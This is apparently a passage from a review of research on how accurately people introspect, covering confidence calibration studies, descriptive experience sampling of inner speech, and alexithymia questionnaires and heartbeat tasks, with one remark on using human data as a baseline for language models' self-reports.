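The simplest way to compare people's sensitivity is to make them all equally accurate. Fleming, Weil and colleagues did this with 32 people in *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure* (2010). On each trial, participants saw two brief displays of six striped patches and said which display contained the one patch with a stronger contrast than the others. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer kept adjusting the contrast to each person's performance, and everyone ended up between 70% and 74% correct.

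Their type-2 areas ranged from 0.55 to 0.75, a spread about as wide as the gap between Ben and Anna. The small remaining differences in accuracy did not significantly predict who had a larger area.

The researchers also scanned everyone's brain. People with higher introspective accuracy scores tended to have more grey matter at the front of the right prefrontal cortex, and the white matter connected with this region also varied with their scores. Neither task performance nor average confidence correlated with the amount of grey matter there. This is some evidence that the behavioural differences are real, because pure noise in the scores would be unlikely to correlate with anatomy. But 32 people is a small sample for a search across the whole brain. Fleming, Weil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from a correlation whether the anatomy causes the ability, and that experience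 may have shaped the anatomy.

Later work points to the hippocampus as well as the prefrontal cortex. Allen, Glen and colleagues (2017), in *Metacognitive ability correlates with hippocampal and prefrontal microstructure*, also held task performance constant and found large individual differences, but they emphasise the hippocampus, a region better known for memory. Experiments that disrupt part of the brain with magnetic pulses provide better causal evidence. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026), disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex makes people's confidence less accurate without making them worse at the task.

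Rahnev, Desender and colleagues (2020) combined 145 data sets, covering 8,787 people and almost four million trials, in *The Confidence Database*. For 4,768 of these people, they measured how steeply the chance of being right rose with confidence. The average slope was 0.096, with a standard deviation of 0.064, so the slope for a person one standard deviation above the average was five times as steep as for a person one standard deviation below it. However, the slopes don't correct for task performance, and the 4,768 people came from 71 data sets, so part of this spread must reflect differences between the tasks.

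For 293 people, or 6.1%, the slope was negative, meaning they were right more often when they were less confident. About a third of them had done fewer than 50 trials, were close to guessing, or had given the same rating almost every time. Rahnev, Desender and colleagues found no such explanation for the other 197. Their negative slopes may not need a special explanation, because a bell curve with this average and spread would put nearly 7% of people below zero.

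Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, used the same database to measure how M-ratios vary among people who had done at least 400 trials and were clearly better than chance. The median was about 0.8, and about 95% of people fell between 0 and 1.6, with about 2.4% below that range and 2.4% above it. A typical person loses about a fifth of the evidence behind her answers when she rates her confidence, but individual scores range from almost no insight to well above the supposed ideal of 1.

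Guggenmos calls the most extreme scores unrealistic, and they were more common in studies with fewer trials. Meta-d′ is also sensitive to a small number of bad ratings. When Rahnev shifted the ratings on 2% of trials in one data set by one point in the wrong direction, the average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98. Sometimes pressing the wrong key could lower a person's score by as much. The true range is therefore narrower than the measured one, by an amount that depends on the reliability of the scores, which a later section covers.

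### Could people score well without monitoring themselves?

A person can have a high type-2 area without looking inward. Rahnev and Fleming show why with an extreme case in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (2019). Suppose an experiment has 100 trials, half with obvious displays and half with invisible ones. A person gets all 50 obvious ones right and 25 of the invisible ones right by guessing. If she is confident only on the obvious trials, and on all of them, her type-2 hit rate is 50 out of 75 and her false-alarm rate is zero. That gives an area of 0.83, higher than Anna's, although she only had to notice which displays were obvious.

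Real experiments are less extreme, but they offer similar cues, such as the speed of an answer. Across 4,089 people in the Confidence Database, the average correlation between confidence and response time was −0.24, so people tended to be more confident when they had answered quickly. Fleming and Dolan describe theories in which people infer their confidence from cues like speed and ease, instead of judging it directly from the strength of the evidence or memory.

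Other people can see many of these cues too. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), participants watched another agent's answers and estimated its confidence. They gave higher estimates when the target was easier to see and when the agent answered faster. Their estimates averaged 55 when the agent was right and 45 when it was wrong. If a person judges her own confidence in the same way, she is not introspecting in the sense used here, because an outsider could judge it that way too.

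Making every trial equally hard prevents people from using the clarity of the display to judge which answers are wrong. Rahnev and Fleming tested how much this matters by reanalysing the 2010 experiment, in which the contrast had varied as the computer adjusted it. For each person, they kept only the trials at that person's most common contrast, about 122 out of 500. The average type-2 area was 0.034 lower on these trials than on the full set, and the average M-ratio was 0.178 lower. Varying difficulty had therefore inflated the scores, which helps explain how some people reached an area of 0.75 when an ideal observer with their accuracy would get about 0.7 at most. But the drop was modest, and even the lowest scorer in 2010 had an area of 0.55, so the group as a whole was still above 0.5 once the contrast was constant.

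The inflation may not have been equal for everyone. People who saw a wider range of contrasts had a bigger gap between their full score and their single-contrast score, and they tended to have low single-contrast scores. Rahnev and Fleming conclude that inflation mostly adds noise and weakens correlations with measures such as brain structure. This is plausible, but they calculated inflation by subtracting the single-contrast score from the full score, so anyone whose single-contrast score was low by chance would seem to have high inflation.

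Keeping the contrast constant also leaves other cues in place. The odd patch in the 2010 experiment could appear in any of six positions, and some may have been easier to see than others. Response times also varied, but speed alone is unlikely to explain most of the variation in a person's ratings, since a correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 6% of it. The correlation differed a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so some relied heavily on speed or something closely related to it, and others hardly at all.

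Another reply is that people who are equally accurate at a task differ in how well their confidence tracks whether they are right, and that magnetic pulses to the brain can impair one of these abilities without the other. These findings count against the simplest theory, that people base their confidence directly on the evidence they used to answer. The cue theory is compatible with them, because a person could be bad at interpreting cues, or lose that ability, and still do well at the task.

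There is also some evidence that people judge themselves with the same abilities they use to judge others. Katyal and Fleming describe an experiment in which thinking about another person's mental state made people's confidence ratings less accurate, while a different but equally demanding task did not. They add that children learn to rate their confidence explicitly at around four or five, about the age when they begin to pass tests of understanding other minds. Even so, a person may apply these abilities to private information. She might interpret her own hesitation as she would a friend's, but also notice a lapse of attention that nobody else could see.

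A direct test of whether confidence comes from introspection would use an observer control, like the one Morris and colleagues used when studying people's reasons. An observer would see the participant's displays, answers and response times, and rate how likely each answer was to be right. Standard confidence experiments don't include this comparison, so a good M-ratio shows that a person's confidence is informative, but not that it came from introspection.

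### Being right and knowing why

Someone can be rightly certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia and have no idea where she learned it. Confidence research measures only how well people can tell whether their answers are right, not whether they know how they reached them. Researchers calculate an M-ratio from the correct answers, the person's answers and her confidence ratings. A person with a high M-ratio may therefore know which of her answers are likely to be wrong and still confabulate, giving a false account of where they came from. These methods also need correct answers, so Morris and colleagues could not have used a type-2 curve to score their participants' choices of home, since there is no correct home to choose.

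A person can also get a lower score on confidence measures despite describing their experience accurately. Fleming and Lau consider someone who vividly hallucinates the target and reports with high confidence that it was there. The researcher counts this as a confident error, which lowers the person's measured sensitivity, even though the report may accurately describe what they saw.

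## What does sampling everyday experience show about self-reports?

Researchers can check people's confidence against the right answers, but they have no such standard for checking reports of what was going through someone's mind at a particular moment. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who began working on this problem in the 1970s, has tried to get better reports of such moments rather than score their accuracy. His results suggest that people's general descriptions of their own minds are often very inaccurate, although some psychologists think he has compared the wrong things.

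### How descriptive experience sampling works

According to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling*, a participant in Hurlburt's descriptive experience sampling (DES) wears a random beeper during her ordinary day and collects about six moments over roughly three hours. At each beep, she notes whatever was in her experience just before it sounded. Investigators interview her within 24 hours, while her memory is fairly fresh. This cycle repeats for 4 to 10 days, depending on the study.

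Interviewers always begin by asking the participant what, if anything, was present in her experience at the moment of the beep. "What were you thinking?" would be a worse question, because it assumes that she was thinking. If she mentions a mental picture, an interviewer might ask whether it had a border or not, or whether she isn't sure. If she says "I'm always talking to myself", the interviewer brings her back to that one moment, as Petitmengin's interviewers brought people back to a particular choice. Phrases like "I suppose" are a sign that she may be guessing. Hurlburt calls the attempt to set aside everyone's assumptions, including the interviewers', "bracketing presuppositions".

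He also thinks people are poor at this until they have practised. The investigators discard the first day's samples and treat each interview as training for the next day's beeps. Afterwards, one of them writes a description of each moment and the others comment on it. In one sample, a man was pacing around his flat and arguing in his head. At the beep he was silently saying "whatever". He felt frustrated, with heat and pressure behind his eyes and restless energy in his arms and legs.

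Five kinds of experience come up often in these descriptions:

- Inner speaking is saying words silently, like the man's "whatever".
- Inner seeing is having a mental picture of something that isn't there.
- Feeling is experiencing an emotion, such as the man's frustration.
- Sensory awareness is attending to a sensation for its own sake. A driver who is struck by the particular yellow of a road marking has it, but one who merely steers by the marking does not.
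- Unsymbolized thinking is having a definite thought without any words or pictures. One participant was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck, but she was neither saying this to herself nor picturing either vehicle.

### Large differences between people

In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt used DES to estimate how common these five kinds are among 30 students. According to *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* (Alexander, Hedrick and Stark, 2024), the students received six beeps a day on three separate days, with an interview within 24 hours. The analysis used ten moments from each student. Inner speech occurred in 26% of the moments overall, but individual students ranged from 0% to 75%.

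Ten moments is a small sample of anyone's life, so some of that range must be luck. Sensory awareness occurred in 22% of moments overall. If every student had really had it at that rate, two or three of the 30 would have had none in their ten moments, and almost certainly nobody would have had it in all ten. But nine students had none, and one had it every time. Feelings varied similarly, from none in five students to 90% of moments in another. Luck doesn't explain differences this large, though a few beeps on one unusual afternoon could have exaggerated them.

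### General estimates run much higher

DES takes hours of skilled work for each participant, so Hurlburt's group tried to replace it with a form that takes minutes. For *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (2019), Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues gave 260 students the Nevada Inner Experience Questionnaire, which has two questions on each of the five kinds. For inner speech, students marked a line from "never" to "always" to show how often they talked to themselves in their inner voice, and a line from "none" to "all" to show how much of their inner experience was inner speech. The researchers scored each mark from 0 to 100 and averaged the two.

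| Kind of experience | Share of sampled moments, 2008 | Average questionnaire score, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner speaking | 26% | 68% |
| Inner seeing | 34% | 66% |
| Unsymbolized thinking | 22% | 38% |
| Feeling | 26% | 74% |
| Sensory awareness | 22% | 62% |

The table compares two different groups of students, so it can't show that any one person was wrong. Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, addressed this by giving questionnaires and DES to the same people. The questionnaires produced frequencies two to four times as high as DES did, and the researchers called the two sets of estimates "irreconcilably discrepant".

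The questionnaire data give another reason to doubt the self-reports, one that doesn't depend on trusting DES. Heavey and colleagues wrote two questions on each kind of experience, meant to ask essentially the same thing in different words. Yet students' answers to the two inner speech questions had a correlation of only 0.33. Many students who ranked high among their classmates on one question must therefore have ranked much lower on the other. The researchers consider this correlation acceptable for such a short scale, but it makes the questions a poor way to learn which students talk to themselves most.

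A phone app study shows that the problem is worse for some kinds of inner speech than for others. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech*, asked 51 students to fill in a general questionnaire about their inner speech. For two weeks, the app then alerted them twice a day at random times and asked them to rate similar statements about that moment. The students had no interviews or training, and they answered 63% of the alerts on average.

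| Type of inner speech | Correlation between general answers and sampled moments |
|---|---|
| Shortened compared with normal speech | 0.69 |
| Containing other people's voices | 0.46 |
| Back-and-forth conversation | 0.30 |
| Evaluating one's own behaviour | 0.03 |

People who said their inner speech was generally abbreviated also tended to report this when the app prompted them. But people who said they generally used inner speech to judge themselves were no more likely than others to be doing so at the sampled moments. With 51 people, the true correlation for self-judgment could be as high as about 0.3, which would still be weak.

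Some of the mismatch could come from people answering the general questionnaire inconsistently. Thirty-six students took it again at the end, and their answers about self-evaluation had a correlation of only 0.42 with their earlier ones. But that much inconsistency would still allow a correlation of up to about 0.65 with the sampled moments, so it can't explain one close to zero. The students' general answers about back-and-forth conversation were very consistent (0.81) and still matched the sampled moments poorly. People can evidently hold a stable view of their inner life that only weakly predicts what they report from moment to moment.

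Alderson-Day and Fernyhough suggest that people overestimate how typical self-critical thoughts are because those thoughts stand out in memory. This seems plausible, but their comparison also has a built-in bias. The general questionnaire was about what a person's inner speech is like when it happens, whereas participants answered the app's questions even at moments when they may have had no inner speech. App scores were therefore bound to be lower. This bias explains the drop in average scores better than it explains the weak correlations.

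The two weeks of alerts did not significantly change the students' general answers. If people learn to describe their experience better by sampling it, as Hurlburt believes, answering a few questions on a phone doesn't seem to be enough.

### The objection that the methods measure different things

Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, reject the conclusion that questionnaires inflate the frequency of inner speech. Thomas Brinthaupt helped create one of the questionnaires in the 2021 comparison, the Self-Talk Scale, in which people rate how often they talk to themselves in particular situations, such as after doing something they regret. The score doesn't measure how often those situations arise. Brinthaupt and colleagues compare this with umbrellas, since the share of people carrying one should be higher on a rainy day than on any given day.

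They are right about the limitation of the Self-Talk Scale, which Heavey and colleagues had noted in 2019. They also argue that random beeps will underestimate self-talk because it is usually a response to some event, but this doesn't follow. Random beeps catch such events as often as they occur, just as a survey on random days will include the right share of rainy ones.

Brinthaupt and colleagues' objection is weaker for the Nevada questionnaire, which includes a question explicitly about the portion of a person's inner experience that each kind takes up. They reply that students can't have treated this as a real proportion, because their average answers for the five kinds don't add up to 100%. But one moment can contain several kinds, which is why the DES figures add up to 130%. The students' answers add up to about 283%, which would mean that a typical moment contained nearly three of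 the five kinds. Either the students greatly overestimated or they used the line to express something vaguer than a proportion. Either way, their marks are a poor record of how often each kind occurred.

Brinthaupt and colleagues also argue that DES participants may leave out inner speech that doesn't seem worth mentioning, because interviewers avoid naming the things they are interested in. In an earlier experiment by Uttl and a colleague, people who had watched videos of car accidents rarely mentioned that the road was dry, but were almost always right about it when asked directly. DES participants have several days to learn what their interviewers care about, which makes omissions less likely but also makes participants more likely to start reporting what the interviewers seem to want.

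Sample size is a problem for both sides. In the 2021 data, people's questionnaire scores and their DES frequencies had correlations close to zero, which Brinthaupt and colleagues take as a sign that the two methods measure different things. But they also calculate that with 12 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.57 to 0.57. Samples this small can't show whether the people who score highest on the questionnaires also talk to themselves most.

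Hurlburt does not appear to have published a direct reply, but his 2026 commentary *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* bears on one of the complaints, that nobody has used DES to predict behaviour. Psychologists usually judge a measure by its validity, which includes whether it predicts what a theory says it should. Hurlburt says DES aims instead for fidelity, meaning a faithful description of an experience. This is a reasonable aim, but it leaves open how anyone could tell that a description was unfaithful.

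### Schwitzgebel's doubts and Hurlburt's defence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people are often wrong even about their current conscious experience. He tested this view against DES in *Describing Inner Experience* (Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel, 2007), for which he and Hurlburt interviewed a young college graduate called Melanie about what she was experiencing when her beeper sounded. The book includes the transcripts and the two men's disagreements about what she had said. By the end, Schwitzgebel was still unwilling to accept DES, though he hoped that it or a successor might one day justify trusting such reports.

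In *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (2013), Schwitzgebel calls himself "a despairing and conflicted friend" of introspection. He reserves the word "foes" for people who think they have a far better way of finding out what they want to know. Theories of consciousness need to explain what people experience, and scientists learn about that largely from reports. If the reports are unreliable enough, Schwitzgebel argues, scientists may be unable to reach a well-founded consensus on a theory.

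Critics have pointed out that he picks hard cases. He accepts that some facts about experience are too obvious to get wrong, and generalising only from the hard cases is as unfair as generalising only from the easy ones. A DES interview involves both kinds. The woman who was wondering about the car and the truck is unlikely to be mistaken about the topic of her thought. It is much harder for her to tell whether the thought came in words, which determines whether her moment counts as inner speaking or unsymbolized thinking.

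Hurlburt argues that DES removes the usual causes of error. Participants report on a single moment soon afterwards, an interviewer questions their assumptions, and they get better with practice. These conditions are close to those Nisbett and Wilson thought a fair test of introspection would need. Early twentieth-century psychologists also trained their observers, but their field collapsed when rival laboratories could not agree. *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity* argues that DES differs from their work because they sought the basic elements underlying experience, while DES participants describe only the experience itself. In one reliability study, two investigators separately interviewed the same participants and agreed well on how to classify their moments. This suggests the interviewers were reliable, but both depended on the same person's account, so any mistake in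 it would have affected both classifications.

Piccinini (*Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, 2010) defends the method differently. On this account, the investigator helps make the observation by asking for more detail, correcting apparent mistakes and drawing the conclusions, and other scientists can examine every step. This answers the charge that DES is too private to be science. It also makes a DES description joint work, so even a perfect one wouldn't show how well the participant introspects alone.

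In 2018, Hurlburt's and Schwitzgebel's research groups published very different results on inner speech during reading. Moore and Schwitzgebel found that readers reported silently speaking the text about 59% of the time. In a DES study by Brouwers and colleagues, the figure was about 3%. Hurlburt (2018), in *On Investigating Inner Experience*, attributes the gap to differences between the studies, including how much training participants had, which moment they were reporting on and what they took inner speech to be. An untrained reader might, for instance, assume that understanding a sentence involves hearing it.

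That could be right, but repeated interviews may also lead people to discount a faint inner voice that really was there. In their research review *Inner Speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) mention the concern that DES interviews may shape the experiences people report. Other sampling studies without such interviews have also produced high figures. When Alexander and colleagues sampled 23 adults with aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by a stroke, the participants reported inner speech at more than 78% of the sampled moments. They were much older than the students in the DES studies, and the disorder itself may have affected the result, so this is only a hint that the interview lowers the numbers. If it does, the lower numbers could be more accurate or less accurate, and nobody has an independent count of inner speech to check them against.

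### Checks against the brain

*Investigating Multiple Streams of Consciousness* describes how researchers have combined Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES) with brain scans. Each participant trained for four days in everyday life, then lay in a scanner for nine 25-minute sessions with no task except to stay awake with their eyes open. Four beeps sounded through the headphones in each session, and researchers interviewed the participant immediately afterwards. This produced 36 moments per person, each with a description and a record of brain activity.

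Alexander and colleagues summarise a study of this kind that compared spontaneous inner speech with inner speech produced on demand. When participants deliberately spoke to themselves to judge whether words rhymed, activity fell in Heschl's gyrus, which includes the brain's main area for processing sound, and rose in a region involved in producing speech. At moments when DES participants reported spontaneous inner speech, activity rose in Heschl's gyrus but did not change significantly in the speech region.

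This is some evidence that the reports tracked something real, since we wouldn't expect empty reports to coincide with activity in a hearing area. But it doesn't give researchers a way to check the accuracy of individual reports. That would require a known signature of inner speech, and the natural way to find one is to ask people to talk to themselves and see how their brain activity changes. The study suggests that this signature would be wrong for spontaneous inner speech. Researchers could look for the signature in spontaneous moments instead, but they would have to rely on the participants' reports to identify those moments.

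Hurlburt has also tried behavioural checks. One participant, Fran, said her mental pictures had no foreground or background. He showed her an image that most people see switching between two faces and a vase, and she said she saw both at once without any switching. Her answer fits her earlier claim surprisingly well, but it is another self-report, and someone with an odd way of describing what she sees would probably use it both times.

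### Different experiences, different accuracy or different words

Suppose Maya reports inner speech at four of her ten beeps and Tom reports it at two of his. Perhaps Maya talks to herself more often. Perhaps both were talking to themselves at four beeps, but Tom failed to notice it at two of them. Or perhaps their experiences are very similar, but Maya counts wordless thoughts as "talking to myself" and Tom doesn't. Their reports would be the same in all three cases, but only in the second is Tom a worse introspector than Maya.

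DES deals best with differences in wording, because interviewers keep asking what a participant means until they think they understand her. It can't separate differences in what people experience from differences in what they notice. Collecting more beeps wouldn't help, since Tom could miss half of his inner speech every week for a year, and his reports would be stable but inaccurate. In *What goes on in the resting-state*, DES participants in a scanner differed greatly from one another, while each person's experience changed little between sessions. The differences are therefore unlikely to be just noise, but they could be in what people experience or in what they notice.

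The same uncertainty affects a current dispute over whether some people have no inner speech, a condition that Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) call anendophasia. They presented four studies in support of it, and Lind (2025) replied that nobody had shown that it exists. Both sides cited findings from DES. A student who reports no inner speech at any of ten beeps might never have it, might have it rarely, or might not recognise it.

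The range from 0% to 75% therefore shows how much reported experience varied, and psychologists can't convert it into a distribution of introspective accuracy. No one knows which of Heavey and Hurlburt's 30 students was the most accurate, or whether the typical student was right 60% or 95% of the time.

Even when researchers can't check a self-report independently, they can detect an error if one person gives two incompatible accounts of the same thing. If someone's general estimate of how often she has inner speech is three times the frequency in her own beep samples, at least one of the figures is badly wrong. Donald, a DES participant, said before sampling that his experience was mostly anxiety. In many of his samples he was angry at his children, and he denied that this was a pattern until the investigators showed him the samples.

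This matters for choosing a human baseline because general questions are the easiest kind to ask both people and language models. A researcher could ask 1,000 untrained people how often they think in words, ask a model a similar question about its own processing, and compare the answers. The human answers would show how people describe themselves, but a model that matched them could be matching beliefs that are wrong by a factor of two or more.

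## What does alexithymia show about knowing one's own feelings?

Alexithymia is a trait marked by difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. Someone with strong alexithymia might notice that her stomach is tight after a meeting but not know whether she is angry, anxious or just hungry. Researchers mostly measure the trait by asking people general questions about themselves, the same method that gave doubtful results for inner speech.

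### What the term covers

Clinicians noticed alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's feelings and telling them apart from bodily sensations, long before anyone had a good test for it. According to *Development of a structured interview* (2024), Peter Sifneos introduced the concept after observing this difficulty in psychosomatic patients, whose physical illnesses seemed to have partly psychological causes. Luminet and Nielson (2024), in *Alexithymia*, trace similar observations to the 1920s but date the concept to the 1970s. They complain that the name, from the Greek for a lack of words for feelings, leads people to mistake alexithymia for a purely verbal problem.

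Researchers broadly agree on three components:

- Difficulty identifying feelings. A person under stress may feel a general distress without knowing whether it is anger, fear or anxiety.
- Difficulty describing feelings to other people.
- Externally oriented thinking, a habit of attending to outside events and practical details more than to one's own reactions.

Some researchers also count a limited imagination as part of alexithymia, and *Is a Constricted Imaginal Capacity a Component of the Alexithymia Construct?* (2026) lists it as part of the original model. Luminet and Nielson consider its inclusion unsettled, partly because some studies found more fantasising in people with alexithymia.

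Externally oriented thinking is a poor indicator of introspective accuracy, because someone who rarely thinks about their feelings may still describe them accurately when asked.

### Scores and cut-offs

Most studies use the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale (TAS-20). People rate statements such as "I have feelings that I can't quite identify" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals run from 20 to 100. As *Improving the measurement of alexithymia in autistic adults* explains, seven statements are about identifying feelings, five about describing them and eight about externally oriented thinking. Researchers usually classify anyone who scores 61 or more as alexithymic. Because 40% of the statements are about externally oriented thinking, two people can both score 61 and have very different difficulties.

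The newer Perth Alexithymia Questionnaire has 24 statements, rated from 1 to 7, with separate statements for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. *Exploring alexithymia with the French Perth alexithymia questionnaire* (2025) identified eight typical patterns of answers among 481 people in Belgium who completed a French version. In some of these patterns, people had difficulty only with negative emotions, so measuring the two separately seems worthwhile.

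Luminet and Nielson describe a clear consensus that the difficulties vary along a continuum and that everyone has them to some degree, so the cut-off of 61 does not mark off a separate kind of person. The scale is also too imprecise for one point to matter much. In *Alexithymia and Impaired Mentalization*, Bagby, Zito and colleagues (2025) gave it to 211 Canadian students. The spread and consistency of their answers imply that a typical score is off by about 5 points, so a student who scored 61 could easily have scored 56.

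With this cut-off, the usual estimate is that about 10% of the general population has alexithymia. *Influence of alexithymia severity in the healthy population* (2025) gives that figure, along with 40–60% for patients with psychosomatic illness. But rates vary a lot between samples. In *Factors associated with alexithymia among the Lebanese population* (2019), 21% of adults scored above the cut-off. *Investigating alexithymia in autism* combined nine studies and found average rates of 50% among autistic people and 5% in the comparison groups.

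Some of this variation may come from the questionnaire. Luminet and Nielson cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) in which the TAS-20 worked similarly for patients and non-patients but differently across translations. A higher rate in one country may therefore partly reflect how people there understand the statements.

### Asking people about what they may not notice

Clinicians have long reported that people with alexithymia are usually unaware of it, and are often bewildered when a spouse complains that they never talk about their feelings. If that is right, many of them should disagree with the questionnaire item "I have feelings that I can't quite identify" and get a low score, the same problem that Katyal and Fleming saw in asking people to rate their own memory. The questionnaire still has some value, because people can know about their own weaknesses, such as singing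 out of tune, though often only because somebody told them.

To see how serious the problem is, researchers have compared people's TAS-20 scores with other measures.

| Compared with TAS-20 self-ratings | Whose judgment it uses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perth questionnaire | The same person's | 0.67 to 0.76 |
| Structured interview, Japanese patients and version | A clinician's, after questioning the person | 0.49 |
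| TAS-20 reworded for informants | A friend's or relative's | 0.15 |
| Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale | A rater's, from written answers to a test | −0.12 |

High scores are good on the last test and bad on the TAS-20, so perfect agreement between the two would be −1. Agreement with the TAS-20 weakens as measures rely less on people's opinions of themselves. Van Bael, Scarfo and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis*, quote the figures for the Perth questionnaire, and *Age and gender effect on alexithymia* reports the figure for the interview.

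Luminet and Nielson note that a different interview, the Toronto Structured Interview for Alexithymia, also agrees well with the TAS-20, and they take this as support for self-report. It does provide some support, because a clinician can ask for examples and notice vague answers. But the clinician still relies on what the person says, so someone with a mistaken picture of her emotional life could give misleading answers in both the interview and the questionnaire.

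Friends and relatives provide a more independent check. Bagby and colleagues asked each student to name someone who had known them for at least a year, and had that person rate the student on the same 20 statements. The informants' ratings averaged 55.6, while the students' own ratings averaged 49.2. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 17% of the students would be above the cut-off by their own ratings and about 29% by their informants'. Students and informants also barely agreed about which students had the most difficulty. Their agreement was 0.15 on a measure that is lowered by the difference in averages, and the ordinary correlation, which ignores that difference, comes to only about 0.18.

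The students did not realise how others saw them. When they guessed how their informants would rate them, their guesses closely matched their self-ratings (0.80) but hardly matched the informants' actual ratings (0.16).

Bagby and colleagues conclude that the students underestimated their own alexithymia. That may be true, but the informants could be wrong instead, since nobody else can feel a student's confusion about whether she is sad or tired. If that fully explained the disagreement, we might expect better agreement about describing feelings, which other people can observe, than about identifying them. Agreement was instead 0.12 for describing and 0.23 for identifying, although the difference could be due to chance. Informants who felt closer to the student did not agree with them more, but nearly all were close, so this is a weak test of whether closeness matters. The study is also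 little help in understanding severe alexithymia, because the average student scored well below the cut-off.

### A test of emotional awareness

The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale uses a task instead of people's ratings of their own abilities. People read 20 short scenes, each involving another person, and write how they and the other person would feel. Raters score the answers from 0 to 5. "I'd feel sick" gets a low score, and an answer that combines distinct emotions, such as disappointment and relief, gets a higher one.

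*The Relationship Between Alexithymia and Emotional Awareness* (Maroti, Lilliengren and Bileviciute-Ljungar, 2018) combined results from 28 samples totalling 2,857 people. The average correlation between TAS-20 alexithymia scores and scores on a test of emotional awareness was −0.12, so TAS-20 scores account for about 1.5% of the variation in test scores. Correcting for unpublished studies weakened the correlation to −0.09. Results were similar for patients and healthy people. Both measures are consistent enough that random noise can't explain such a weak relationship.

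In one Swedish study that Maroti and colleagues discuss, almost 20% of people reported little alexithymia but did worse than others on the test, and 15% reported a lot but did better. On average, people who reported more alexithymia did slightly better. They also tended to be perfectionists, so some may have been holding themselves to a high standard. In another study, raters watched recorded interviews with psychiatric patients without knowing the patients' TAS-20 scores. Patients who reported more difficulty describing emotions expressed them better than the others did.

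These results are a serious problem for using the TAS-20 as a measure of ability. Maroti and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to judge their own emotional awareness, or that the two instruments measure different things. Both could be true. The awareness test uses imagined scenes and gives credit for complex answers without checking whether the respondent would really feel that way. Someone who is good at describing fictional characters' emotions might therefore score well with little insight into their own.

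### Low mood

People who feel bad also tend to score higher on the TAS-20. *Alexithymia in Young Adults With Substance Use Disorders* describes a study of patients with depression, panic disorder, eating disorders or substance use disorders. Each group scored higher than healthy people, but the differences disappeared when the researchers adjusted for anxiety and depression. Scores on the awareness test don't usually correlate with low mood, which may be one reason they match TAS-20 scores so poorly.

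But the adjustment could remove too much. If not knowing what you feel makes you more likely to become depressed, adjusting for depression hides part of a real difference in alexithymia. *Depression May Not Be Related to Impaired Interoceptive Sensibility* (2025) offers some evidence that alexithymia can be distinguished from depression. It compared 88 depressed patients with 50 healthy people on a questionnaire about bodily awareness. The depressed patients with alexithymia reported less awareness than the other depressed patients, who did not differ from the healthy group.

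Long-term studies also suggest that the TAS-20 measures more than a passing mood. People's scores change over time, but their ranking relative to one another changes much less. When outpatients took medication for depression, their depression and alexithymia scores both fell, but the improvement in depression did not explain the fall in alexithymia. Luminet and Nielson take results like this as evidence for a stable trait. Such results rule out the idea that a high score reflects only temporary low mood, but they are weaker evidence against a lasting tendency to judge oneself harshly, which would also be stable.

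### Sensing the body

Since emotions usually involve bodily changes, some researchers think alexithymia is basically a problem with interoception, the perception of signals from inside the body, such as a heartbeat or hunger. *Clarifying the relationship between alexithymia and subjective interoception* (2021) calls this the "interoceptive hypothesis" and accepts that the two are related, but disputes that one can be reduced to the other.

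Van Bael and colleagues combined 32 studies, with 7,819 participants in total, of what people say about their bodies. Alexithymia correlated at 0.57 with reported confusion about bodily states and at −0.30 with how accurately people thought they perceived bodily signals. It was almost unrelated (−0.05) to how much they said they noticed their bodies.

The questionnaires may partly overlap, since the TAS-20 includes statements like "I am often puzzled by sensations in my body". Ottley‐Porter, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Impact of Sensation‐Related Items*, removed six statements that might be about bodily sensations. The correlation with self-rated bodily accuracy weakened only from −0.44 to −0.39 among 330 people, and from −0.49 to −0.42 among another 476. The overlap in wording therefore explains little of the relationship. But both scores are self-ratings, so someone who generally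 thinks she is bad at noticing her own states will score poorly on both.

A heartbeat looks like an ideal way around this, because a machine can record it. In the most common task, a person sits still and counts her heartbeats without taking her pulse. Her accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats

If a woman's heart beats 70 times and she counts 63 beats, she scores 0.90. But a man with the same heart rate who doesn't feel his heartbeat, and knows that a resting heart beats a little more than once a second, could guess 65 and score 0.93.

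Murphy (2023), in *Interoception*, argues that the task therefore can't show whether anyone perceives their heartbeat at all. Its scores correlate only weakly (0.21) with those from heartbeat detection tasks, in which people judge whether tones or lights are in time with their heart. Defenders point out that people often score similarly when they repeat the counting task, but Murphy replies that people's beliefs about their heart rate could be just as stable. Murphy used the task in much of her early work and has decided not to publish her remaining data from it.

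Detection tasks have problems too. Murphy says about 70% of people don't pass the best of them. People also differ in how long after a heartbeat a tone has to sound before it seems simultaneous, so someone who feels every beat can give the wrong answers. *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* (2026) concludes that the usual two-choice version is a poor test of both accuracy and insight. People may also feel their heartbeat from outside, through the vibration of the chest wall. *Disentangling interoceptive abilities in alexithymia* (2021) notes that this depends partly on body fat and blood pressure.

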